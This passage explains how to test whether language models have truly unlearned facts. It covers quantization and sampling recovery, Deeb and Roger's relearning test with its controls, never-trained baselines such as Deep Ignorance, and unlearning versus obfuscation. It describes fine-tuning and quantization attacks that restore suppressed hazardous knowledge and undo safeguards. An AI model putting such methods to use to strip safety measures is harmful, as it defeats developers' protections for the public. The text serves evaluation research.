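Gradient ascent looks thorough in three of the columns but not in the elimination column. A benchmark with only direct and chain questions, like those used in most earlier work, would not have shown this.

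Qian and colleagues also tried to recover answers in three ways that add no new information. They sampled answers instead of using greedy decoding, repeated the key words of the question, and quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Quantization can reverse unlearning because unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding undoes the changes. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, recommends quantization as a test because rounding can't teach a model anything about the removed subject.

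Quantizing Llama after unlearning by gradient ascent recovered 85.7% of the lost answers to direct questions and 88.5% of those to multi-hop questions. The recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions in 40 of 54 comparisons across all models, unlearning methods and recovery methods.

But some of those multi-hop answers may be guesses. For example, one question is about the continent where a man called Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model that never learned he was French might well answer "Europe" because of his name, and there are few continents to choose from. Elimination questions may also narrow the possible answers by themselves. The benchmark doesn't include a comparison with a model that never learned the facts, so it can't distinguish such guesses from recovered knowledge.

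### The relearning test

A more direct way to look for removed facts is to fine-tune the unlearned model and see whether they come back. If the training examples include the tested facts, however, the model may simply learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others:

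1. Choose facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
4. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

One of their datasets pairs major events of the 20th century with the years they happened. They fine-tuned on 628 questions ($T$) and tested on 157 others ($V$). The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the training can't have supplied the tested answers. If unlearning had taught the model a general habit of withholding these dates, training on $T$ could undo the habit for $V$ as well.

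The test is a stand-in for a stricter definition. Consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, which is correct, or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, and the training data had reflected that, complete removal would leave the final weights no different in any predictable way. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger then require the mutual information between the final weights and the answer to be zero:

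$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a large model, but high accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$ is evidence that the condition fails.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. These were RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on material to keep, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned facts in ordinary prose and fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. To allow for anything the model learned about the question format, they gave the original model the same fine-tuning and compared the two:

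$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

When unlearning did little damage to other knowledge, most of the facts from the model's original training were still there, with a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 80%, a model that guesses among four options has a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% then means 70.4% accuracy, which is about 83% of the original model's lead over guessing.

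RMU was one of the methods tested, so a model can still hold most of the facts it was trained to forget even when its output, first-token and probe accuracy all suggest that they are gone. Jang and colleagues had described RMU's removal of knowledge as robust, but they didn't fine-tune their models.

### Checking the relearning test

Deeb and Roger checked their test on invented people with random birth years, which no model could know beforehand. A model that had never learned these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning on $T$. That is a little above guessing, but it is the best result from many combinations of learning rate and training time, which favours lucky results. The control supports the claim that learning one birthday doesn't help a model predict another.

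In a second check, they built a model that suppressed the birthdays but still stored them. They taught it the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the upper half, while training the model to keep other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the relearning test quickly brought it back to 83%.

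When unlearning could change the whole model, the results for the birthdays differed from those for facts learned in original training. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to remove. Invented facts allow the cleanest comparison with a model that never learned them, but success at removing them may not carry over to facts from original training.

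Low accuracy on $V$ doesn't prove removal either. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, reversing the unlearning for $T$ might not restore the facts in $V$. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it is hard to apply to a skill such as programming.

A model may also fail to recover because unlearning has damaged it generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning attack to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the removed subjects rose by 27 points in the version unlearned with RMU and by 30 in the one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Some versions that recovered little had already collapsed on other tasks, so their apparent resistance to relearning wasn't selective forgetting. Unlearning had barely changed others, so they had little to recover.

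The rise in accuracy after fine-tuning can mislead when two methods start from different accuracies. A model that goes from 30% to 60% gains three times as much as one that goes from 50% to 60%, but both end up with the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore takes versions with nearly equal accuracy before the fine-tuning and compares their accuracy on held-out facts afterwards.

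### Comparison with a model that never learned the material

Researchers have also measured how quickly an unlearned model relearns the removed subject itself. Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline. If a model recovers in 200 steps, it may have had the knowledge all along, or 200 steps may be enough for any similar model to learn it.

The missing baseline is a twin like the one in the brewery example, trained without the material and given the same fine-tuning. These figures are invented:

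| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 30% | 62% |
| Never trained on the material | 30% | 38% |

The unlearned model gains 32 points and the other model gains 8, so 24 points of the recovery are unlikely to be new learning. If the other model had also reached 60%, nearly all of the gain could have come from new learning or practice with the question format. The comparison has to use a limited number of retraining steps, because a model can learn the material from scratch if retraining is unlimited. For this reason, *Open-MMUnlearning* recommends reporting recovery at each budget and doesn't accept high accuracy after unlimited retraining as sufficient evidence.

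Such baselines take much less compute to train for small image models. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies the comparison to image classifiers that have unlearned a category. It treats a high recovery score as evidence of leftover information only if the score exceeds that of a matching model retrained without the category. *UNO* (2025) does the same for image generators. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, but the results differed sharply between datasets. Each result came from a single run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

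O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide one of the closest equivalents for language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the hazardous biology that WMDP is meant to represent. A first filter flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. One version of the filtering removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In another, a trained classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering didn't reduce the total amount of training text.

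The filtered models did poorly on the targeted biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing safeguards added after training in several hundred steps or fewer. Learning the material from scratch therefore seems to take far longer than recovering it, so if a model regains the subject within a few hundred steps, most of what it regains is probably not new to it. A strict comparison would need the same model size, text and learning rate in both cases.

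The filtered models may lack background knowledge as well as the targeted facts, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. That would slow the filtered models' learning and make an unlearned model's recovery look like stronger evidence of suppressed knowledge than it is. A few relevant documents may also have passed through the filter, which would have the opposite effect.

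The filtered models hadn't stored the missing information, but they could still use it when the researchers put it in the prompt. A test that supplies the relevant facts therefore can't show whether a model has stored them.

### What unlearning should achieve

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning requires more than getting a model to stop giving the information. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue that it does, and that many methods obfuscate a fact by adding false ones. An obfuscated model may say Berlin when asked where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, but may still correctly answer yes when asked whether he was born in Rantzau.

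They propose that an unlearned model should be as uncertain as one trained without the fact. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers, $D$ its training data and $F$ the fact to remove, the condition is

$$H(\text{answer};\, D \text{, after unlearning}) \approx H(\text{answer};\, D \setminus F)$$

An obfuscated model would usually have lower entropy, because it concentrates probability on a few false answers. But a model that gives Berlin a 95% probability has low entropy whether or not it still stores the true birthplace.

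Sun and colleagues propose an unlearning method that trains a model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. Afterwards, their model declined to answer 92.7% of open-ended questions about the people it was meant to forget. They regard refusal as a sign of unlearning, since a well-behaved model should admit that it doesn't know. However, they had adjusted the learning rate until the model refused such requests, and the method trains directly on the kind of probabilities that their multiple-choice test measures. Their results show that the model's answers became uncertain, but a relearning test would better check whether its weights still held the facts.

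Equal probabilities may not match those of a model trained without the fact. Such a model might guess from Wattenbach's name that he was born in Germany, and so prefer Rantzau to Vienna. It could also deduce some facts from others. According to Qian and colleagues, researchers who work on "deep unlearning" want to prevent such deductions too, which is a stricter aim than matching a retrained model, since that model could still make them.

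Deeb and Roger's condition concerns the weights rather than the answers, and they accept that it may be stricter than safety requires, since a developer could in principle protect users by making information hard enough to reach. But they note that resistance to attacks is difficult to measure and that researchers have overestimated it before. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are public, anyone can modify a downloaded copy and the developer can't recall it, so suppression offers little protection if a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo it.
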